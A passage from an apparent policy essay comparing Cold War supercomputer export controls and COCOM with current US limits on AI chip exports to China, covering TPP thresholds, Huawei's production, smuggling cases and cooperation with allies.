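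The supercomputer rule has two main weaknesses. First, it depends on what the exporter knows, and a dealer selling a few servers at a time may not know how many a customer already has. The Bureau expected the new rules on the use of exports, which also covered chip factories, to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the rule on chips and the computers containing them. Second, the rule counts 64-bit and 32-bit operations, which scientists need for simulations, but much AI work uses 16-bit or shorter numbers. A cluster of chips designed only for short numbers could be very powerful for AI and still fall well below 200 petaflops under the rule.

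A later rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2025, was intended partly to regulate the spread of large clusters of advanced chips around the world. It introduced national allocations that required exporters to total the TPP of the chips they sent to each country. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The August 2026 text on CustomsMobile still mentions the allocations and still includes an instruction for applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an order, which comes to 15.8 million for 1,000 H100s.

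### Memory bandwidth and the H20

The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it could read data from its memory about a fifth faster. It is much slower at training a model, which requires an enormous amount of arithmetic. The faster memory helps more when a model is answering a question, because the model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the chip must read nearly all of the model's stored numbers from memory.

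If those numbers occupy 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 could produce text faster for a single user. The H100 regains its advantage when it answers many users at once, because it can read each number once and use it for several users.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, said its MI308 needed a licence too. The government left the TPP limits unchanged, but it brought back link speed as a criterion 18 months after removing it and added memory bandwidth.

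It did so by notifying the companies directly. Export rules let officials impose a requirement on a single company this way, and the 2022 rule included such a power for supercomputers and chip factories. A notice can take effect immediately, before other buyers can build up stocks. But the memory limit, unlike the TPP limit, was not in the published regulations, so an engineer designing a new chip could not look it up there.

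In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. The reversal made sales possible again but left the licence requirement in place.

### The limits of January 2026

The next change started with two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow their sale to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

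The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the announcement by setting two performance limits. From 15 January, officials would consider an application to export a chip from the United States to China on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They would still normally refuse applications for chips that met or exceeded either limit. The H200 and MI325X still need a licence because the rule did not change the limits in the 2023 definition.

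AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and lists its memory bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit of 21,000 is therefore less than one percent above the TPP of the MI325X, one of the two chips Trump had named. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have chosen 21,000 to allow the two chips Trump had named, since it gives no separate military or technical reason for the figure. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, said controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

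Three of the rule's conditions affect which chips can qualify. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. For any product, the total TPP exported to China cannot exceed half the total that American customers have received. Together these conditions rule out designing chips for China, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20.

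An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. Under MTOPS and APP, by contrast, exporters calculated a rating on paper from the manufacturer's claims. Testing would expose a chip that was faster than its documents stated, but not one that later went to a forbidden user.

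The Bureau of Industry and Security defined memory bandwidth to include connections to memory both inside and outside the chip's package, whatever the designer calls them. But if a chip reaches distant memory through its links to other chips, the exporter may count that traffic as link speed instead. The applicant must report link speed, but the rule does not limit it.

The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. This figure is a poor guide to how many chips China will receive, because one application can cover thousands of chips, officials can still refuse it, and buyers may decline the chips. When the rule appeared, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited an earlier report in which David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the H200. This early judgment by one official does not establish how many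 chips were shipped.

### TPP beside CTP and APP

The 2023 rule still used APP for complete computers and for the technology needed to develop and produce them, so today's regulations contain two measures of computing speed, APP and TPP. The table compares these measures with CTP, the formula used to calculate MTOPS.

| | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Whole-number and floating-point operations, adjusted for word length | Floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more | Operations of any length, multiplied by their length in bits |
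| Effect of halving 64-bit numbers to 32 bits, at the same speed | Rating falls by a third | Rating falls to zero | Rating falls by half |
| How it combines processors | Extra processors usually count in part, depending on memory and links | Adds them, with a higher weight for vector processors | Adds the processing units on one chip |
| What it omits | Memory speed, ordinary networks | Shorter numbers, memory speed, ordinary networks | Memory speed and size, links between chips |
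| What it applies to | Complete computers until 2006, and processors sold separately | Complete computers since 2006 | AI chips, and equipment that contains them, since 2023 |

TPP corrects one fault of CTP, which overrated chips that work twice as fast on numbers half as long. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both rates give a TPP of 4,992. On 64-bit numbers, the only kind that APP counts, it performs 19.5 trillion, which would give a TPP of 1,248.

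Under the correction, an operation on shorter numbers counts for proportionally less, which is reasonable if a program needs the extra precision. But if engineers can run a model on 4-bit numbers with almost no loss of quality, a chip that handles 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones can do up to four times as much useful work with no change in its TPP.

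## Whether AI chip thresholds erode as MTOPS did

The MTOPS limits eroded mainly because ordinary processors got faster, users could link machines into clusters, and regulators had a policy of letting the limits rise with the market. Foreign competition mattered much less. All of these pressures now apply to AI chips, but their strength differs.

### Gaming and workstation cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in October 2022. It performs about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold. The 2022 rule did not apply because the card had no fast links to other chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test a year later, the controls covered the card. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090D, which had about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of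 about 4,700.

When single chips passed the 2,000-MTOPS notification level in 1999, President Clinton raised the level. In 2023 the government kept its limit, and Nvidia slowed its most expensive gaming card to comply. This was practical because the rule affected one high-end card from one company, whereas a similar policy in 1999 would have required Intel, AMD and Motorola to slow the processors in ordinary personal computers.

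Cheaper gaming cards are approaching the limit slowly. By Nvidia's published figures, its second-fastest model had a TPP of about 3,100 in 2022 and 3,600 in 2025. At that rate it would reach the limit of 4,800 in about 2029. The fastest model, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, well above the limit, but Nvidia has reportedly stopped making it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*.

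For now, China gains more from the number of these cards than from their speed. The same article, citing the Financial Times, says Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year. The companies use them mainly for simpler work, such as processing a user's question before the model writes its answer. The article lists the RTX 5090 among the cards that comply with the controls, which is doubtful given its TPP. The RTX 5090s may have been the slower version that Nvidia makes for China, or they may have been exported under the notice procedure or smuggled in.

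By October 2026 Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million of a new workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said its partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. Some buyers may have ordered more than they wanted because they expected rationing.

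If the card's TPP is just under 4,800, 3 million of them could do as much arithmetic as about 910,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, expects Huawei to produce in 2026. At 5 to 10 percent of the orders, the figure falls to 90,000 to 180,000. The cards also lack Nvidia's fast links and read memory at 1,398 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of the B300's speed, so they are poorly suited to training large models.

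### Many weak chips in place of one strong one

In the 1990s, a buyer could use parts that American companies sold freely to build a cluster that was faster than the limit. A Chinese company that wants to do this now has to use Chinese chips or slower American ones.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has centred its plans on large clusters. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while a comparable Nvidia system has 72 chips in one rack. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, though it did not say how large they were.

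The extra chips cost money and use electricity. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 2,000 trillion. Matching the arithmetic of one B300 takes nearly seven 950DTs, which would cost about $135,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price, against $40,000 for the B300. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system used nearly four times the power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack to do about 1.7 times the arithmetic.

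Huawei's 950DT is much closer to the B300 in memory speed. Two 950DTs can read data as fast as one B300 and would together cost about the same. A buyer therefore loses less by using Huawei's chips to run a finished model than to train a new one.

The network becomes harder to build as the system grows. In the 384-chip system, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei could not achieve this in its next system, which connects up to 8,192 chips. That design puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group and joins eight groups through another layer of switches. Data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network but not how much the network can carry from one half to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how well the whole system would train a model.

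Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping chips that exchange the most data close together. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek has not given up on Huawei, however. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is a large installation, which would match the arithmetic performance of about 24,000 B300s.

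Huawei's announced system sizes are a poor guide to what it can deliver. It says its largest clusters could support a million processors, but its new Ascend 960 system has 4,096 chips, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Huawei had earlier planned for 15,488.

American chips below the limit can also form clusters. In early 2025 three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, calculated that the companies would need almost 500 separate data centres to stay within the supercomputer rule, and thought it much more likely that they would break it. Its calculation allows about 2,700 H20s per site. The chip's standard 32-bit speed implies a limit of 4,546, which would still require nearly 300 sites. Soon afterwards the American government cited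 the supercomputer rule when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence.

In November 2026 the government went further and set a limit for whole data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence if a data centre, or several linked ones, will give Chinese-owned companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 750 H100s. The MTOPS rules never counted a cluster's combined performance this way.

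### How many chips China can make

The supply of chips limits the size of a Chinese cluster. In the 1990s that supply was effectively unlimited, because Intel and its competitors made processors by the million and sold them worldwide.

Estimates of Chinese output disagree, partly because one chip may contain two pieces of silicon and some sources count the pieces rather than the chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 of its best model, the 910C. Bloomberg's sources implied only about 300,000 910Cs that year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives the Financial Times' figures for 2026.

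| Source | Huawei, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 | All Chinese companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (forecast of September 2025) | 805,000 | Below 1 million | No figure |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) | No figure |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | No figure |
| Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware | No figure | 1.6 million | Up to 3.5 million, about 1 million of them made abroad |

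Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 because Huawei was running out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they thought Chinese factories could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That part of the forecast held up well, as Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will go into about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. But Huawei also designed a chip that uses slower, more common memory, and Epoch AI counts 750,000 of those. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei uses it for the part of the work that needs arithmetic more than memory speed.

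Chip counts also overstate China's computing power relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Even if every other Chinese chip were as good as Huawei's, the Financial Times' total for China would amount to less than a tenth of Nvidia's computing power.

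Huawei's new chip, the 950, is weaker by this measure than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. Huawei had obtained, in violation of American controls, more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon for the older chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. For the 950, it depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with a less reliable process. Huawei also made each piece smaller, probably so that fewer would contain a defect.

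SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, its next generation of chips. According to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, while TSMC takes three for similar processes.

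Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia will also get much more computation from each gigabyte over that period, so if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

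Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, as Patel and colleagues' one-year forecast showed. In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027 and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

The legal test of foreign availability requires comparable quality and sufficient quantity. A Chinese company already makes a chip, the 950DT, with a TPP of about 8,000, so the 4,800 limit is out of date on quality alone. IFP argued in 2025 that the 910C failed the test on quantity. The 950 also fails on quantity if Chinese demand exceeds 5 million chips a year, the figure given by the Financial Times.

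### A fixed limit and a rising one

Officials let the MTOPS limits rise because they wanted to control only rare computers. The 2022 AI chip limit had a different purpose. Three weeks before the government released it, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A fixed limit serves that aim because the gap between it and the best chip grows every year.

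The last column of the table shows what the limit would have been if the government had kept it at a constant fraction of the performance of Nvidia's best chip, from the H100 onward. The TPP values for the B300 and Rubin come from Epoch AI's figures for 4-bit arithmetic.

| Nvidia chip | First shipped | TPP | Multiple of a fixed 4,800 limit | Limit if it rose with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
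| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 10,900 |
| B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 11 | 16,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 29 | 42,500 |

With a fixed limit, a Chinese buyer restricted to chips at that limit would have needed about three to match an H100 and would need 29 to match a Rubin. A rising limit would keep the number at about three.

In practice, Huawei's chips now matter more than the export limit. Nvidia's Rubin does 17.5 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT, which is the gap Chinese companies face if they buy at home. Raising the limit from 4,800 to 8,000 would give them many more chips, though none better than they can already get.

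The January 2026 rule went well beyond 8,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications for chips with a TPP of up to 21,000 on their merits. Going from 4,800 to 21,000 in 39 months means doubling about every 18 months, not much slower than the 15 months the MTOPS limit took between 1996 and 2002. The comparison is imperfect because computers below the MTOPS limit needed no licence, while exporters still need one to ship any H200. But if officials approve most applications and later raise the 21,000 figure for the next chip, the control would erode much as the MTOPS limit did.

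China's government has so far reduced the effect of the change. According to the Financial Times, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. These chips would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

A fixed limit becomes more burdensome over time because it covers more ordinary products every year. If Washington had left the MTOPS limit at 7,000, it would have applied to a server with only two Itanium chips by 2002. Nvidia now similarly complains that the controls are outdated because they cover gaming products released almost five years ago. So far this affects a few expensive cards. The limit would be much harder to defend if it covered the graphics chip in an ordinary laptop.

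### James Lewis's case against the controls

In *H200*, James Lewis, a former State and Commerce Department official, treats MTOPS as a warning. He argues that buyers got around the limits by combining slower chips, and that chips improved so steadily that officials could never keep the limits up to date. He adds that the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which by his count now ranks third in the world. He expects chip controls to strengthen China's AI industry and thinks the United States would do better to capture the market.

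He cites other American controls as further examples. After the Toshiba affair, the United States tightened its rules on machine tools, and he says this drove American toolmakers out of business. When the United States stopped exporting satellites to China, European companies developed parts free of American content. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own. India's PARAM supercomputer would be another example.

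The list contains mostly failures, so it cannot show how often controls fail. Lewis does mention designs for parts of military jet engines as a success, and says this depended as much on protecting the know-how to build them as on protecting the products. The effect of export controls is also hard to separate from Chinese subsidies and ambition. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests it would pursue its own chips even if American companies could sell freely, in which case those companies might not capture the market Lewis wants them to have.

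Recent events support part of his prediction. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the restrictions had cut the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huawei took much of that business. Epoch AI is otherwise sceptical of Huawei's prospects, but accepts that Chinese AI companies could now improve Huawei's software by finding and reporting faults, as American companies have done for Nvidia.

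Defenders of the controls reply that the failures came from slow and careless administration. IFP points out that Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for months before the government closed the gap, and that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of HBM because plans to control it leaked almost six months early. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was always the bans on advanced chips, not money. IFP wants faster updates, limits on memory speed and a way to check which country a chip is in.

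But their best reply to Lewis concerns the materials and machines for making chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. If that estimate is right, the controls have kept the Chinese industry much smaller than it would otherwise be.

But their calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have wanted all those chips. Many would have bought Nvidia's instead if they had unrestricted access to them. Controls on finished chips push customers towards Huawei, while controls on HBM and lithography limit what it can sell them. Lewis's argument is strong against a policy that controls only finished chips, but weaker if the controls on HBM and lithography also work. He could still be right in the longer run. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030 to make up for its older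 process, and American controls don't cover most of the tools it needs to bond two layers.

### The 1995 premises applied to AI chips

The Stanford researchers asked whether three conditions held: important problems needed fast computers, adversaries could work on those problems, and governments could control the machines. China clearly has the scientists and engineers to meet the second condition, since DeepSeek trained leading models on chips that Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market.

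The need for advanced chips is plausible but less precisely established than the need for supercomputers was in 1995. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and more computing power also lets a finished model spend longer on a hard question. But a company can use slower chips if it buys more of them and waits longer. The Stanford team could say how many MTOPS a particular sonar or weather program needed, while the Bureau of Industry and Security has published no such figure for the 21,000 limit.

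Controllability is the weakest of the three. The Stanford researchers expected a manufacturer to lose track of its products once sales reached several thousand, at most, and Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. The chips are small enough to carry, and many reach their users through other companies. Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. Tencent, for example, has a deal to lease 100,000 from Oracle in South-East Asia. If those are B300s, they would provide at least a quarter as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026.

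The November 2026 rule is meant to close that route and gives existing operators 90 days to obtain licences. It followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Prices show that the controls still have an effect. In October 2026 a B300 system that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China. A buyer there can evidently get one system, so the B300 is already uncontrollable by the Stanford definition, but a buyer who needs 10,000 would have to find that many for sale and pay more than four times the normal price.

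## Whether COCOM's record applies to allied controls on China

In September 2025 Lind and Mastanduno drew three lessons from COCOM for today's controls on China:

- Export controls tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and tempts allies to defect.
- COCOM did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and China is better than the Soviet Union was at getting and using them.
- COCOM caused bitter disputes between allies, although conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now.

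Neither of them wants to abolish the controls. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review podcast about the article, Mastanduno says controls are worth the effort if the list stays short, but he expects them to make only "a modest contribution" to staying ahead.

### Whether controls keep expanding

President Biden's officials promised "a high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why the number of controlled technologies grows. Most advanced civilian technology also has some military value, so officials can make a case for controlling nearly all of it. Presidents use export controls to punish behaviour that has little to do with the technology. And politicians in Washington gain by accusing their opponents of being soft on the adversary.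 After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, for example, the government put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List.

In October 2023 the Biden administration extended the licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

The number of items on COCOM's lists more than tripled by the middle of the Korean War, fell by more than half by 1958, and fell sharply again in 1990 and 1991. These counts are crude, because one item can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. But they suggest that crises expanded the embargo and that allied pressure or better relations with Moscow shrank it. The United States mostly loosened its computer controls in the 1990s.

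The United States has also both eased and tightened its controls on China recently. It relaxed its treatment of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026 and made the rules on foreign data centres stricter in November. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after the H200 decision, found no substantive update to the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, so it evidently did not count that decision as one. Lind and Mastanduno had thought the controls would probably keep growing under President Trump.

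The allies had a stronger case against using controls for bargaining. In spring 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had allowed sales of both again, reportedly in exchange for China loosening its controls on critical minerals. According to Mastanduno, allies objected that Washington had told them what to restrict and then made a side deal.

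### What China obtains and what it can do with it

The Soviet Union acquired much Western technology but could not make full use of it. Lind and Mastanduno think China can make full use of the technology it acquires. Its companies took foreign solar and battery technology and now supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. When the Netherlands refused to sell China its best lithography machines, the chipmaker SMIC bought older ones and used them to make Huawei's AI chips.

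Their account of how banned technology reaches China combines different kinds of cases. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory obtained Intel and Nvidia chips despite a ban dating from the 1990s. These were server processors and gaming cards, not specialised AI chips, and versions of them were on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping website. This is strong evidence that controls cannot keep a modest number of ordinary chips from a weapons laboratory, as the clusters of the 1990s had already suggested. It is little help in judging whether a company can smuggle in enough advanced chips to train a leading AI model.

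The success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which shocked American investors in January 2025, exposed a gap in the 2022 rule more than a failure to enforce it. The company had trained its models on H800s, which were sold legally.

Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may be making China more innovative, citing research on Chinese companies that filed more patents after the United States imposed anti-dumping duties on them. But those duties made it harder for the companies to sell in America and, unlike export controls, did not stop them from buying components. Scarcity probably has pushed Chinese engineers to write more efficient software, but Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek has also published many of its methods, so American companies with more chips can use those methods too.

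Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, agree that the Soviet Union's larger problem was using the technology it had acquired. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Galeev and Sastry see a milder version of this waste in China, where companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, though Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better. China uses foreign technology much better than the Soviet Union did, but some of the chips it obtains are still underused.

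### Smuggled AI chips

Estimates of smuggling are rough because outsiders know little about the trade. Lind and Mastanduno cite a July 2025 Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally since the Trump administration tightened the controls. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, although smugglers charge extra for the best models and also sell cheaper ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

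Even the middle estimate is much smaller than the 2.9 million chip dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of the controls. The largest known leak thus came through a manufacturing order rather than smuggling.

Prosecutors have brought cases much larger than those of the 1990s. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. That is about 75 times what IBM's subsidiary received for its computers at Arzamas-16, without adjusting for inflation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to send servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that the group had set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Court records of these cases, like those of the VAX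 smuggling cases in the 1980s, cover only people who were caught.

The comparison with the Cold War depends on the product, because Soviet smugglers had much more success with chips than with supercomputers. Lind and Mastanduno quote analysts who say AI chips usually fit in a shoebox, so even thousands could be smuggled. A single processor is that small, but the most powerful ones normally travel in eight-chip servers that weigh more than 100 kilograms. These servers are harder to hide than a suitcase of microchips, but far easier to resell than a Cray supercomputer.

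Chinese companies also use front companies. American officials told researchers that Chinese and Russian buyers can set one up in days, while exposing it may take years. The 1997 notice procedure relied on agencies recognising a customer's name, so it would not help much against a newly formed company.

### Location checks and site visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not know where exported AI chips are. Galeev and Sastry support a proposal by two other researchers, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, for a registry that would record where each chip is and who owns it. A registry depends on honest reports, so some proposals add an automatic location check, which could work like this:

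1. The chip holds a secret key that identifies it.
2. A trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends it a message.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back.
4. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

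A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot make it arrive early, unless he extracts the key and answers from another machine near the server. He can also disconnect the chip. Officials would then suspect a problem because they received no reply, but they would not know where the chip had gone.

Such checks could cover far more machines than the embassy visits of the 1990s and would not need a Chinese ministry's permission. Like those visits, they could catch a diversion, such as that of the Sun computer in Changsha, but not a sale to the wrong customer, such as the one to Chelyabinsk-70.

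Neither method reveals what a computer is calculating. A location check also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly place every chip in Malaysia. A visitor could at least ask to see the customer list, and could switch on a server to see whether it was a dummy.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups to limit diversion through third countries, much as the 1996 rule had sorted them into four tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions. About 120 countries in the middle group faced national limits, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027 for ordinary licensed sales. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. South Korea had moved up from the second tier in 1996 to the most trusted group,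 while Mexico had dropped from the first tier to the middle group. Israel and the Baltic states, once in tier 3 with China, were also in the middle group. The 1996 rule limited the speed of each computer but let a buyer order any number below the limit, whereas the 2025 rule limited the total computing power a country could import. This addressed the problem of buyers linking permitted machines into clusters, but it also put several NATO members under quotas. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reported that the European Commission protested. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

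### Allies then and now

The most serious dispute of COCOM's later years concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies working on the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister warned that the decision might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

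Lind and Mastanduno use the pipeline sanctions to show how much damage controls can do to alliances, but the damage in that case was limited. President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, NATO survived, and in 1988 COCOM's members agreed at Versailles to enforce a shorter list more strictly.

The table compares the conditions for cooperation, drawing mainly on Lind and Mastanduno.

| | COCOM and the Soviet bloc | Controls on China |
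|---|---|---|
| Threat to the suppliers | Most members belonged to alliances formed against the Soviet Union | Japan feels threatened, South Korea fears antagonising China, and the Netherlands faces no direct threat |
| Trade with the target | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Power to retaliate | Very little in high technology | China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and other critical minerals |
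| Suppliers of the key technology | The United States and its allies | The United States and its allies, with a single company making the most advanced lithography machines |
| How governments decide | Together, by unanimous vote | Separately, after talks with Washington |

The largest difference between the two cases is trade. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) puts trade between the United States and China at $5.2 billion in 1982 and $690.6 billion in 2022. Inflation explains little of that increase. An embargo on the Soviet Union cost most Western companies little because they had never sold much there. By contrast, the chairman of South Korea's SK Hynix has said that his company could not recover from losing the Chinese market.

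China has also retaliated against American controls by repeatedly restricting mineral exports, and it told South Korean companies not to send American military contractors products containing Chinese rare earths. If the United States allowed H20 sales as part of a deal over minerals, this pressure has already changed American policy, which Soviet pressure over technology exports never did.

Having fewer suppliers, however, makes controls easier. When Washington refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency, a French company took the order. Today only ASML in the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. For older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the type SMIC uses, the alternative is Nikon in Japan. An embargo on lithography therefore needs the agreement of far fewer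 governments than COCOM's 17, but it fails if either the Dutch or the Japanese refuse. Lind and Mastanduno treat the concentration of advanced technology among allies as common to both periods, but in lithography it is now much greater. Their claim that controls are harder today is therefore less certain for these machines than for chips.

### National rules and the Dutch dispute

The Wassenaar Arrangement has been little help. EUV machines are on its control list, but members are not obliged to refuse sales. China is not one of its 42 members, but Russia is, and *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022) points out that Russia can block changes to the list because Wassenaar works by consensus. The Soviet Union had no such power over COCOM because it was not a member. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates, sold sensitive goods to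 unstable countries and used Wassenaar's information exchange to gather intelligence.

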